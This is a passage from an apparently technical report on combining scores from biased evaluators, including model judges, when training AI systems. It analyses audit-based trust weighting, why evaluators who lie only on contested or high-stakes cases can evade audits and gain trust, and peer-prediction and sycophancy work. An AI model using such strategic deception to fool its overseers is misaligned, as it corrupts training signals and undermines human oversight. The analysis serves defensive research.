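The method works under a condition called informational dominance, which means that every biased evaluator has a higher expected loss than every truthful one, by some margin $\gamma > 0$. Each audit then shrinks the ratio of biased to truthful weight by a factor of about $e^{-\eta\gamma}$. For example, with eight biased evaluators and two truthful ones, the ratio starts at 4 to 1. If $\eta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, twenty audits reduce it to about 0.03 to 1. Doubling the number of biased evaluators would add only about three audits. The method's main attraction is that it matters little which group is in the majority. Dawid and Skene's method, by contrast, infers reliability from agreement and fails when most evaluators share a bias.

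### What the experiments tested

Ghasemi and Crowley ran three kinds of experiment, each with 80% of the evaluators biased.

The first experiment used a gridworld of 10 by 10 squares. The system earns 20 points for reaching a goal, loses 50 for stepping into lava, and loses 0.1 for each step. One square holds "candy", which is worth nothing, but the biased evaluators report +10 for it. They also report −1 for lava instead of −50. The axiom covers only the lava. When a step into lava is audited, a biased evaluator's loss is 49, and with $\eta = 0.5$ this one audit cuts its weight by a factor of more than 40 billion relative to an honest evaluator. Systems that learned from the mean or median of the scores headed for the candy. The system that used Epistemic Source Alignment suppressed the biased evaluators after a short period and learned to pursue the real goal safely.

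The biased evaluators in this experiment misreport only the candy and the lava, so in a sense they are already context-dependent liars. The method catches them because the axiom covers the lava. If they reported the lava truthfully and inflated only the candy, their loss would be zero at every audit, the same as an honest evaluator's, and their weights would never fall. The average score for the candy would stay at about +8 however long the system trained.

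The second experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose true reward is mostly its forward speed. The biased evaluators penalised any movement. When trained on the average score, the robot learned to stand still. With Epistemic Source Alignment, it learned to hop fast and performed about as well as when trained on the true reward. This is strong evidence that the weights respond to good audits, but weaker evidence that a rough rule is enough for auditing. Ghasemi and Crowley describe the check as a "progress axiom", which tests whether the robot moves forward when it makes an effort, but their list of settings gives the internal signal as the true reward itself. If the list is right, the system received the true reward on about 5,000 of its 50,000 training steps.

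The third was a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among the same ten actions and the situation never changes. Performance was measured by latent regret, the total true reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Over 5,000 rounds, regret grew linearly for the plain average and for Dawid and Skene's method, but levelled off for Epistemic Source Alignment. When Ghasemi and Crowley varied the share of biased evaluators, consensus methods did well at 20%, began to get worse at 40%, and failed once most evaluators were biased. Epistemic Source Alignment got worse only gradually as errors were added to its axiom. In a variant where bias spread through a network of neighbouring evaluators, it cut off evaluators as they became biased.

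Every method failed when there were no honest evaluators. Ghasemi and Crowley report that their method then identifies every source as untrustworthy and lets all the weights go to zero. But in the published algorithm the weights always add up to 1 after an audit, so they can't all go to zero. The method only compares evaluators with one another, and the one with the smallest loss ends up with nearly all the trust. A context-dependent liar can therefore gain that trust if its average loss is smaller than the honest evaluators'.

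### When the liars have the smaller loss

Each of the six raters marks answers as 1 or 0, so the loss at an audit is 1 if the mark is incorrect and 0 if it is correct. If the developer audits answers at random and the audits are always accurate, a liar's expected loss is 0.14 and an honest rater's is 0.20. Informational dominance requires the biased evaluators to have the larger expected loss, so the condition fails, because the liar's is 0.06 smaller.

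The method then rewards the wrong raters. After 100 random audits, a liar has made about 14 mistakes and an honest rater about 20. With $\eta = 0.5$, the liar's weight is

$$\exp\big(0.5 \times (20 - 14)\big) \approx 20$$

times the honest rater's. Luck matters at this scale, and in roughly one case in nine a given honest rater would still be ahead of a given liar. After 1,000 audits luck hardly matters, and the typical ratio is about ten trillion.

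Before any audits, all six raters count equally. On contested answers, a false answer gets an average score of 0.575 and a true one 0.425, so the system already learns to prefer false answers on that subject. After 100 audits, the liars hold about 95% of the total weight, and the scores are 0.91 for the false answer and 0.09 for the true one. The audits were honest and accurate, but they greatly strengthened the system's preference for false answers.

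Auditing only contested answers would reverse the outcome. The expected losses there are 0.95 for a liar and 0.20 for an honest rater, so ten audits would typically give an honest rater about 40 times a liar's weight. But each rater would still have one weight for all subjects, so the developer would also lose the liars' help on routine answers, where they are the best raters available, and accuracy there would fall from 99.5% to about 90%. A single weight per rater can't match the last row of the table, whichever answers are audited, because liars need a high weight on routine answers and a low or negative weight on contested ones.

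### Must an adversary shrink its lies?

Ghasemi and Crowley also prove a theorem about adversaries who adapt to the audits. Let $\sigma$ be the average size of the audit's own error. A truthful evaluator who reports the true reward exactly then has an expected loss of $\sigma$. Let $\delta$ be the average distance between an adversary's reports and the true reward. The audit value is on average only $\sigma$ away from the truth, so the adversary's expected loss is at least $\delta - \sigma$. To keep its weight, the adversary must do no worse than the truthful evaluator, which requires

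$$\delta - \sigma \le \sigma, \quad\text{and so}\quad \delta \le 2\sigma.$$

They conclude that an adversary loses its influence if it lies enough to change the system's behaviour, and can no longer do much harm if it reduces its bias to $2\sigma$. They call this result a "Truthful Nash Equilibrium", after the game theory term for a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.

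Because $\delta$ is an average over all cases, a source can keep it low and still make large errors on some of them. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.05, so the limit on $\delta$ is 0.1. An adversary who is off by 0.1 everywhere meets that limit, but so does one who is exactly right on 90% of cases and off by 1.0, the largest possible error, on the other 10%. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a source that reports the exact opposite of the truth on an entire subject.

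Staying within the limit is necessary for the adversary to keep its weight, but not sufficient. The adversary in this example has an expected loss of about 0.145 per audit, compared with 0.05 for truthful evaluators who never err. After 100 random audits with $\eta = 0.5$, it would have less than 1% of a truthful evaluator's weight. A single trust score would therefore eventually expose a liar of this kind if honest evaluators were perfect.

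Honest evaluators make mistakes in practice, so a skilled liar can lie on some answers and still have a better overall record. Each liar in the example is 15 percentage points more accurate than an honest rater on routine answers, which lowers its expected loss per audit by 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. Lying on contested answers raises that loss by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The liar's expected loss is therefore 0.06 lower than the honest rater's.

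In an experiment that appears to support their theorem, Ghasemi and Crowley let adversaries in the bandit problem adjust only the size of their bias to win back weight, and the bias fell almost to zero. The adversaries couldn't build up a good record in another context, because a bandit problem of this kind has just one situation. An adversary free to choose where it lies could instead keep the lie at full size and tell it less often.

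### Saving the lie for when it matters

The liars in the example follow a fixed pattern regardless of their records, but a source that cares about its record can plan when to be honest. The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person who may be a friend or an enemy. Only that person's actions can show whether they are reliable. A friend becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. This gives an enemy a reason to behave like a friend for a while, telling the truth when little is at stake and then exploiting the trust this builds when the gain from a lie is large enough.

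A simplified example shows when an enemy does better by waiting to lie. Suppose the enemy gains whatever the listener loses, and vice versa, and the listener never trusts the enemy again after a lie. There are three questions with a stake of 1, followed by a fourth with a stake of 10. An enemy who lies on the first question gains 1. An enemy who answers the first three truthfully loses 3, then gains 10 by lying on the fourth, for a net gain of 7. If the fourth stake were only 3, waiting would gain nothing overall, so the enemy would do better to lie on the first question.

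Before the fourth question, the patient enemy and the friend have identical records. If the listener began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the source was an enemy, three truthful answers are no reason to change that estimate, because both types would have given them. The same is true of a thousand truthful answers to trivial questions, if a patient enemy would also have given all of them. In this report's terms, the patient enemy is a context-dependent liar whose lying region is the set of high-stakes cases.

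The simplified version is often too optimistic in having the listener recognise a lie as soon as it has done its damage. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is sometimes wrong, such as insiders and market gurus who make announcements about an asset. The public can't easily tell a lie from an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

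Honest mistakes make it harder to identify a liar among the six raters. If honest raters never erred, one wrong mark would be enough. But they mark 20% of contested answers wrongly and liars mark 95% wrongly, so one wrong mark on a contested answer multiplies the odds that a rater is a liar by only 4.75. Lies are even harder to see in the overall record, because only 100 of the 1,000 answers are contested and an honest rater makes about 200 mistakes overall. A perfectly skilled rater who lied about every contested answer would still mark 90% of all answers correctly.

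Employers often start a newcomer on minor work and promote them as they prove themselves, and a developer might treat a new model judge the same way. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives a reason to be careful about what success on minor work proves. Its model reverses the roles, since the adviser's preferences are known and the person who acts on the advice may be biased. In each period the adviser learns something and reports it, and the other person makes a decision. One biased decision reveals the bias and ends the flow of useful information.

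When the possible bias is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is poor, the best arrangement for both sides is to start with small stakes and raise them over time. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. Starting small helps because a biased decision-maker has something to lose later and so will sometimes act as if unbiased. This arrangement does not expose a biased decision-maker at the start, and neither side would prefer one that did. By analogy, a judge may behave well on minor work because promotions are still to come, so good conduct there does not guarantee good conduct after the last promotion.

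Crowd workers can do something similar by earning weight with honest work and spending it elsewhere.

### How harmful is camouflage?

A source that builds up trust before lying (camouflage) can do more or less harm than one that lies from the start, depending on how one measures harm. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) compared the two in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* and found that camouflage was far from the most harmful strategy.

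In their model, a user asks an adviser about a series of targets, such as sellers in an online market. Each target is equally likely to be good or bad, and the adviser observes which it is and then reports "good" or "bad". With probability $p$, the adviser is honest and always reports what they observed. Otherwise the adviser is an attacker, whose probability of lying each time depends on what they did before. An attacker who gives $k$ honest reports and lies from then on is using "$k$-camouflage".

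Wang and colleagues measure an attack's harm by how much the user can still learn from the ratings. Each observation is worth 1 bit, so $n$ honest ratings from a fully trusted adviser provide $n$ bits, and an attack is more harmful the fewer bits the user receives. How much the user can learn also depends on whether they later find out if past ratings were true. A "blind" user never does, an "aware" user always does, and the paper also covers users in between, who judge past ratings with limited accuracy.

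The table works through the case of two ratings when half of all advisers are attackers.

| Attackers' strategy | Information for a blind user | Information for an aware user |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth once, then lie | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Lie both times | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The most harmful strategy | 0 bits | About 0.21 bits |

Under camouflage, every adviser's first rating is true, so it gives the user a full bit of information. The second rating gives none, because half of the advisers now lie and the user cannot tell which half. If attackers lie both times, a blind user learns nothing from either rating. An aware user also learns nothing from the first rating, but then finds out whether it was true, and so whether the adviser is honest. The user can then believe an honest adviser's second rating or reverse an attacker's, and gains a full bit either way.

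The most harmful strategy against an aware user avoids exposing the attacker. The attacker's first rating is truthful with probability one third. After a truthful rating, the attacker always lies. After a lie, the attacker is equally likely to lie or tell the truth, so an aware user who catches the lie gains nothing by reversing the next rating.

The results are similar for longer series of ratings. Against a blind user, each honest rating that an attacker adds as camouflage gives the user information. Against an aware user, it makes no difference when the attacker starts to lie, as long as they lie eventually, so lying from the start is exactly as harmful as camouflage. For users in between, lying from the start is at least as harmful. An attacker never does the most harm in these cases by starting out honest more than half the time. If users have any ability to judge past ratings, attackers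 can make five ratings completely worthless to them only when at most one adviser in 32 is honest.

These results don't show that a context-dependent liar is harmless, because the measure counts every rating equally. An attacker's true ratings while building trust count as a benefit to the user, and each offsets a later lie of the same size. Sobel's enemy weighs matters differently, and gives away true information on small ones in order to mislead on a large one. The measure also assumes that the user extracts all the information in the ratings, which includes knowing the attackers' strategy and reversing their answers when that helps. A developer who gives each evaluator a single positive weight neither knows the strategy nor reverses any answers.

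Even a small difference in stakes can change the ranking of the six raters. Suppose a mistake on a routine answer has weight 1 and a mistake on a contested answer has weight $w$. The average weighted error per answer is $0.045 + 0.095w$ for a liar and $0.18 + 0.02w$ for an honest rater, and the two are equal at $w = 1.8$. If a contested mistake matters twice as much as a routine one, the honest raters are the better source, even though their overall accuracy is six points lower.

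## What the feedback alone cannot settle

On contested answers, the six raters split into two camps. A developer with enough marks can see the split and estimate how strongly each camp's marks depend on the truth, but cannot tell which camp is honest.

### Two readings of the same marks

Take the contested answers alone, and suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common among them. The probability of seeing a particular set of six marks $y$ is

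$$P(y) = \tfrac12 \prod_{m} P(y_m \mid \text{right}) + \tfrac12 \prod_{m} P(y_m \mid \text{wrong}).$$

A rater with accuracy $q$ marks a right answer "right" with probability $q$ and a wrong answer "right" with probability $1-q$. The probability of the raters' marks on an answer is the sum of two products, one for the case where the answer is right and one for the case where it is wrong. If every right answer were wrong, every wrong answer were right, and each rater's accuracy were $1-q$ instead of $q$, the two products would trade places and their sum would stay the same. We therefore cannot tell from the feedback alone which situation holds.

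So the contested marks have two readings. In one, the first three raters are correct 80% of the time and the last three 5%. In the other, the first three are correct 20% of the time and the last three 95%. Both readings predict every pattern of marks with the same frequency, so collecting more marks does not show which is right.

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, work out what a developer can learn from the marks. They write a worker's reliability as $\theta = 2q - 1$, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Twice the rate at which two workers agree, minus 1, equals the product of their reliabilities. With three workers $i$, $j$ and $k$, the products give

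$$\theta_k^2 = \frac{C_{ik}\,C_{jk}}{C_{ij}},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the product for workers $i$ and $j$. On contested answers, two honest raters agree 68% of the time, two liars 90.5%, and an honest rater and a liar 23%, so the products are 0.36, 0.81 and −0.54. Applying the formula to an honest rater and two liars gives $\theta^2 = 0.54^2/0.81 = 0.36$. The honest rater's reliability is therefore either 0.6 or −0.6, and squaring has removed the sign. The negative product between the camps means only that they have opposite signs.

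Bonald and Combes settle the sign by assuming that the workers' average reliability is positive. Such an assumption is sufficient if it is true and at least three workers are informative. It is true for routine answers, where the six raters' average reliability is 0.75, but false for contested answers, where the average is −0.15. Assuming a positive average there gives the wrong sign and makes the liars appear 95% accurate. Even where the assumption holds, the number of answers needed to establish the sign grows as the inverse square of the workers' total reliability, so a panel almost evenly balanced between truth and falsehood needs a very large number of answers.

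Other crowdsourcing models exclude the problem by assumption. *Crowdsourced Labeling for Worker-Task Specialization Model* (2020) lets a worker be better at some types of task than others, but assumes that accuracy never falls below one half on any type. That is reasonable for workers who lack expertise, but it rules out lying regions. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* suggests justifying the assumption that workers are right on average by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. Under that definition, the majority's answer counts as correct even on a contested subject where the majority is wrong.

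The symmetry is weaker if the developer knows how often the system is right. If 70% of its contested answers are right, then only 30% are right in the flipped world. The marks look the same in both worlds, but a developer who knows the 70% figure can reject the flipped one. The developer has to get that figure from a source other than the raters.

### From two readings to $2^k$

If each rater were equally accurate on all subjects, a flip would have to apply to every subject at once, so the record would have only two readings. Checking a few routine answers would then settle the contested ones too. If accuracy can differ between routine and contested answers, the two groups can flip separately, and the record has four readings.

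| What is flipped | First three raters, routine / contested | Last three raters, routine / contested |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the true reading) | 80% / 80% | 95% / 5% |
| Contested answers | 80% / 20% | 95% / 95% |
| Routine answers | 20% / 80% | 5% / 5% |
| Both | 20% / 20% | 5% / 95% |

Checking routine answers rules out the last two rows. The second row survives, and in that row the honest raters are the context-dependent liars.

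With $k$ regions, there are $2^k$ readings of the feedback. Ten contested subjects give 1,024 readings, and checking nine of the subjects still leaves two readings, because each check settles only its own subject. This is the main reason context-dependent liars are harder to filter than uniformly dishonest sources.

Auditing a single contested answer can be very informative. On about 44% of contested answers, all three honest raters are correct and all three liars are wrong. If the developer audits one such answer, the result favours the true reading over the flipped one by about 439,000 to 1, provided the raters err independently. Audits of routine answers cannot replace this check, however many the developer runs.

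Plausible rules of thumb fail to identify the true reading here. Choosing the reading in which the fewest raters change does not help, because three change in each. Choosing the one with the smallest change leads to the false reading, in which three raters drop by 60 points between subjects, instead of the true one, in which three drop by 90. Choosing the one with the highest overall accuracy also leads to the false reading, where the raters average 84.5%, compared with 83% in the true one.

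This problem affects every way of combining the marks. For any set of marks, the chance that an answer is right in one reading equals the chance that it is wrong in the other, so a rule's accuracies in the two readings always add up to 100%. Using only the three honest raters gives 89.6% accuracy on contested answers in the true reading and would give 10.4% in the flipped one. Weighting by overall accuracy gives 7.7% in the true reading and would give 92.3% in the flipped one. A developer with no reason to favour either reading can therefore expect 50% accuracy from any rule.

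An honest rater and a liar give the same mark to 77% of routine answers but only 23% of contested ones, so a developer who compares the two rates will notice that one of the raters marks contested answers differently from routine ones.

### Two worlds and one stream of scores

The same reasoning applies to a system that chooses actions and learns from scores. Ghasemi and Crowley made it the first theorem in the revised version of their paper on contextual trust. In the theorem, two worlds produce identical evaluator scores but have different best actions. Let $\mu$ be the share of cases in the region where the worlds differ, and $\Delta$ the reward lost there by choosing the wrong action. Any method that uses only the scores must lose at least a fixed fraction of $\Delta\mu$ per round on average in at least one of the two worlds, so its latent regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to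 $T$.

The theorem in the first version of the paper covered only methods that follow the consensus. It left open whether another method, perhaps one that learned to discount majorities, could find the truth. The revised theorem covers every method that doesn't use audits, however it combines the scores.

The published proof has a gap, as a small example shows. Suppose a panel has ten evaluators, two of them honest, and the system chooses between actions A and B. The true rewards are 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B in world 0, and the reverse in world 1. In the proof, the false evaluators report the same scores in both worlds, and these scores match the true rewards in world 1. All ten evaluators therefore report 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B in world 1. In world 0, the eight false evaluators still report those scores, but the two honest ones report 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. The scores are therefore not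 identical across the two worlds, because a minority dissents only in world 0. A system could choose A whenever it saw lasting dissent and B otherwise, and it would soon stop losing reward in either world.

The conclusion also holds when the liars behave differently. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the evaluators are honest, an equal fraction report what is true in the other world, and the rest report the same thing in both worlds. With ten evaluators and $\alpha = 0.2$, two are honest, two report what is true in the other world, and six report the same thing in both.

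| Evaluators | Scores for A and B | In world 0 | In world 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 and 0.4 | Honest | False |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 and 0.9 | False | Honest |
| 5 to 10 | 1.0 and 1.0 | False | False |

Outside the region, all ten evaluators report the true rewards, which are the same in both worlds. The noise in every evaluator's scores follows the same distribution throughout. Each evaluator now produces the same distribution of scores in world 0 as in world 1, so even a system that tracks each evaluator individually cannot tell the worlds apart.

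The loss follows from a short argument. Suppose that in some round inside the region, the system chooses A with probability $p$. Because it has seen the same kind of history in both worlds, $p$ is the same in both. Its expected loss is $(1-p)\Delta$ in world 0 and $p\Delta$ in world 1. These add up to $\Delta$, so over all the rounds the system must lose at least half of $\Delta$ per round in the region in one of the worlds. Since a share $\mu$ of the rounds fall there, the regret in that world is at least

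$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\,\mu\,T.$$

With $\Delta = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$ and 5,000 rounds, the regret is at least 125. The published constant of one quarter would give 62.5. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss loses, on average, exactly half of $\Delta$ in each world, so two worlds with two actions cannot give a constant larger than one half.

Several worlds can produce the same scores. With five actions, the ten evaluators could form five pairs, each reporting 0.9 for a different action and 0.4 for the rest. Any pair might be the honest one, so five worlds fit the scores. A system that has only the scores can't guarantee choosing the best action more than a fifth of the time across all five, and in the worst world it loses at least $0.8\,\Delta\mu$ per round, or 200 over the 5,000 rounds. A smaller honest fraction leaves room for more dishonest groups of the same size.

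The theorem also gives a minimum number of audits, which grows as $1/\mu$. Audits outside the region give the same results in both worlds, so they don't help distinguish them. If the region holds a tenth of the cases, it takes ten random audits on average to reach it, and 29 for a 95% chance of reaching it. A developer who can choose which cases to audit may need far fewer.

### Where the theorem stops applying

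The argument holds only if the false camp is at least as large as the honest one. If honest evaluators are known to be a majority within the region, there are too few others to imitate them, and the developer can follow the larger camp. The honest majority has to exist in the region itself, because a panel that is mostly honest overall can still include a subject on which false evaluators outnumber honest ones.

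Even an honest minority can be enough if the other evaluators disagree among themselves. If each of the eight false evaluators had backed a different action, the two honest ones would have been the largest group that agreed. People's independent mistakes are often scattered like this, but evaluators with a shared bias tend to make the same mistakes, and several judges built on one language model are likely to share a bias.

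A known link between regions also helps. Suppose that subjects range gradually from uncontroversial to bitterly contested, and that no rater's accuracy jumps between neighbouring subjects. The liars' accuracy falls gradually from 95% through 50% to 5%, while the honest raters stay at 80%. In the flipped reading, the honest raters would have to jump from 80% to 20% somewhere. A developer who knows that such jumps don't happen can therefore extend the correct reading from the uncontroversial subjects to the contested ones.

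The learning algorithm in the revised paper assumes another link, that the true reward follows one linear formula in all contexts. If the developer knows where the evaluators are honest, their scores there can determine the whole formula, including its predictions for the lying region. This works only if the trusted cases vary in every feature that matters. A feature that marks a subject as contested is zero on every routine answer, so scores on routine answers cannot determine its coefficient, and the two worlds can differ in that coefficient alone.

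A third way to resolve the ambiguity is to know which way liars bias their scores. Suppose the developer knows that false evaluators only overrate. In world 0, evaluators 3 and 4 falsely give action A 0.4 when it is worth 0.9. This rules out world 0, so the construction fails. If at least one evaluator is honest, the lowest average score for each action is then the true one. If liars are instead known to side with the user, a group whose disputed scores track users' opinions is probably the dishonest one.

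The theorem also assumes that the system does not choose or alter the cases it receives. It therefore does not apply to paired tests, which intervene by showing an evaluator the same case twice with one irrelevant feature changed.

### Medians and corruption budgets

A common defence against bad scores is to replace the mean with the median. As long as fewer than half of the scores are false, the median stays within the range of the honest ones, however extreme the false scores are. A hostile local majority violates that condition. In the repaired example, both actions have a mean score of 0.86 and a median of 1.0, so neither statistic distinguishes them.

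Both the mean and the median score can also rank a worse action above a better one, as they do for the panel in Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, which has two honest evaluators, three contextual liars and five yes-men. Ignoring noise, an action worth $R$ in the half where the liars are dishonest gets two scores of $R$, three of $1-R$ and five of about 1. The mean is $0.8 - 0.1R$, which falls as the true reward rises. The median is halfway between 1 and the larger of $R$ and $1-R$, so it ranks actions by their distance from 0.5. An action worth 0.1 gets a median of 0.95 and ranks above one worth 0.8, which gets 0.9.

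Another body of work limits the total amount of corruption. In a bandit problem, an adversary adds $c_t$ to the reward that the learner sees in round $t$, and the results bound the learner's regret in terms of the total corruption over all $T$ rounds, $C = \sum_t |c_t|$. Some earlier bounds grow with $C\sqrt{T}$, which is how Ghasemi and Crowley describe the bounds in general, but better ones add a term in $C$ instead of multiplying by $C$. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm with regret of order $d\sqrt{T} + dC$ for $d$ features when the learner knows $C$, which matches the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm gives less weight to observations with high uncertainty, where corruption would do the most damage.

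Neither kind of bound helps against a context-dependent liar, because the liar's budget $C$ grows with the number of rounds $T$. Suppose the average score is off by 0.5 on a tenth of the cases. Then $C = 0.05T$, or 250 after 5,000 rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret over those rounds cannot exceed 5,000. The $C\sqrt{T}$ term is about 17,700, and the additive term, with 20 features and ignoring constants, is 5,000, so neither bound rules out a system that is wrong in every round.

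A better analysis cannot remove the dependence on $C$. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that an adversary can set all rewards to zero for the first $C$ rounds, during which the learner can do no better than guess.

The problem is worse when the learner doesn't know $C$, as is usual with evaluators. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if a learner does nearly as well as possible when there is no corruption, a corruption budget of order $\sqrt{T}$ can make its regret grow in proportion to $T$. Such a learner rarely tries an action that looks bad, so the adversary has to falsify only those few trials. If a liar's errors add 0.05 to the total corruption each round, the total passes $\sqrt{T}$ after 400 rounds.

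This result depends on the adversary seeing the action before choosing the corruption. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) distinguishes such attacks from corruption that the adversary must choose before seeing the action, and reports that in the second case the adversary needs a budget proportional to $T$ to do the same damage. Evaluators see an answer before they score it, so they fit the first case. But the distinction hardly matters for an evaluator who lies in a fixed share of cases, because that evaluator's budget is already proportional to $T$.

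### A short list of candidates

If the data cannot identify a single answer, a method might still narrow the possibilities to a few. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study this approach, known as list-decodable learning, in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They assume that a fraction $\alpha$ of the data comes from the distribution of interest and that the rest can be anything, including data chosen by an adversary. Their method returns a short list of estimates with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth.

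They start from the same symmetry. When $\alpha$ is one half, the false data can be a shifted copy of the real data, and nothing in the data shows which copy is real. The problem is manageable because the adversary faces a trade-off. False data that resemble the real data can shift the estimate only a little, and false data that would shift it a lot form a separate cluster. For estimating an average when $\alpha$ is at most one half, the error is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the real data.

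A small set of verified data is then used to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of $\log m$ verified points for $m$ candidates. If the candidates are the $2^k$ readings of $k$ regions, $\log m$ is proportional to $k$, which agrees with the count of one check per region.

This approach would miss the problem if the developer applied it to all the marks at once. Routine answers make up 90% of the six raters' marks, and honest raters supply half of the remaining 10%, so 95% of the marks are truthful. With $\alpha = 0.95$, there is little reason to return a list, but a single answer could have a small overall error and still be wrong about the whole contested subject. The list becomes useful only when the developer treats the contested answers separately, where $\alpha$ is one half.

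*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) addresses a weakness of the earlier algorithms, whose candidates were too imprecise. Even a developer who used verified points to pick the best candidate was left with that candidate's error. This imprecision is a secondary concern for a lying region, because the candidates are usually far apart.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, by the same three authors, had already applied the idea to raters and contains an earlier, sound version of the two-world argument. Dishonest raters copy the behaviour of the reliable ones but with the items shuffled, so they praise different items with the same consistency. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, only the manager's own ratings can show which group to trust. The paper's method looks for large groups of raters who agree. If at least a fraction $\alpha$ of all raters are reliable, there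 can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. The manager rates a few randomly chosen items and compares each group's ratings with their own.

The manager's work doesn't increase with the number of raters or items. It grows roughly as $1/(\beta\epsilon^2)$, and each rater's work as $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$, when the goal is to select a fraction $\beta$ of the items whose average quality is within $\epsilon$ of the ideal selection. But the guarantee covers only average quality, so a selection can meet it despite errors confined to a rare subject. Protecting a subject that makes up a tenth of the items requires an $\epsilon$ well below 0.1. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the manager's work by about 100 and each rater's by about 10,000, so treating the subject as a separate problem would take much less work.

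### Scoring raters against one another

Peer prediction is meant to work without verified answers. It pays each rater according to how their report compares with other raters' reports, using a rule designed so that a rater does best by being honest when the others are honest. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain many of these rules as paying a rater for the mutual information between their report and a peer's, meaning how much one report helps to predict the other. Distorting a report can't add information, so a rater can't gain by doing it.

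Reversing every report doesn't lose information either. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if a truthful mechanism has no prior knowledge of how the signals are distributed, it cannot pay honest raters strictly more than raters who all swap "good" and "bad". *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) finds the same limit when there are two symmetrical answers, even if the mechanism knows the distribution. When the answers are not symmetrical, the mechanism can use that knowledge to pay honest raters more, for the same reason that a known base rate can distinguish honest reports from reversed ones.

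The payments are misleading for the six raters because liars earn more than honest raters. If the developer scores each subject separately and pays each rater the average mutual information with the other five, a liar earns about 0.35 bits per answer and an honest rater about 0.17. These figures are the same on routine and contested answers, so lying does not reduce the liars' payments.

Pooling the two subjects penalises the lie, because the relationship between the camps is no longer consistent. A liar's payment falls to about 0.30 bits, but an honest rater's falls by the same amount, to 0.12. The penalty gives a rater who cares only about payment some reason not to switch sides, but it doesn't show who switched.

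*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) considers the collective flip of no practical concern because raters are extremely unlikely to coordinate on it. This argument is persuasive for strangers who would have to agree on a scheme, but less so for model judges, which can acquire the same bias from similar training without coordinating, or for people who share a false belief.

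Peer prediction has nevertheless had some success with language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that rewards based on mutual predictability, computed by a model with only 0.135 billion parameters, restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training. This is possible when honest answers predict one another better than false ones do. But among the six raters, the liars agree with one another on contested answers more often than the honest raters do.

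Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used a peer-prediction rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum against sycophancy itself. They sample a group of responses from one model to the same question. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how the group will answer. The main part of the score is

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share of the group giving this answer}}{\text{predicted share}},$$

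so it rewards answers that are more common than the group expected. If 70% answer "true" when the group predicted 60%, "true" earns about 0.15 and "false" about −0.29. A second part rewards accurate predictions. On a set of true/false questions, training on this score reduced the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from the user from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training used no correct answers.

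Mytsyk and colleagues state that the hidden quantity their method recovers is the model's own belief, which may differ from the truth, so the method doesn't contradict the two-world argument. A sycophantic model that knows the right answer but abandons it under pressure still has a true belief to recover. A model with a false belief earns the reward by reporting that belief honestly. Swapping "true" and "false" in every answer and prediction would also leave all the scores unchanged.

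Finally, raters may agree on something that is easy to observe but irrelevant. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students grading one another's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but seeing its length does not. If all the students grade by length, they agree perfectly and collect their rewards. Gao and colleagues prove that when such signals exist, no mechanism in a broad class can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward, because the mechanism cannot distinguish the intended signal from the irrelevant one. A panel of model judges that all favour longer answers would present the same problem.

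Gao and colleagues propose a simpler alternative. With some probability, a trusted grader such as a teaching assistant also marks the essay, and the student's reward depends on agreement with that mark. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. This makes honest grading the best choice whatever the other students do, and Gao and colleagues show that it needs fewer trusted marks than the peer-prediction schemes they compare it with. If a student lies only about essays on the contested subject, the trusted marks have to cover that subject too. If the teaching assistant marks only routine essays, the student loses no reward by lying about the others.

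## Finding the contexts in which an evaluator changes its answers

The two-world argument applies to a developer who only collects scores. A developer who can also edit the cases can learn more, because some features of a case don't affect its right answer. If changing one of those features changes an evaluator's verdict, the evaluator is at fault, whatever the right answer is.

### The paired test

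Suppose a developer suspects that a rater marks answers on a contested subject to suit the user. A paired test of that suspicion goes as follows:

1. Choose the feature to vary. Here it is a sentence in which the user states an opinion. Other candidates are who wrote the answer and what will follow from a bad grade.
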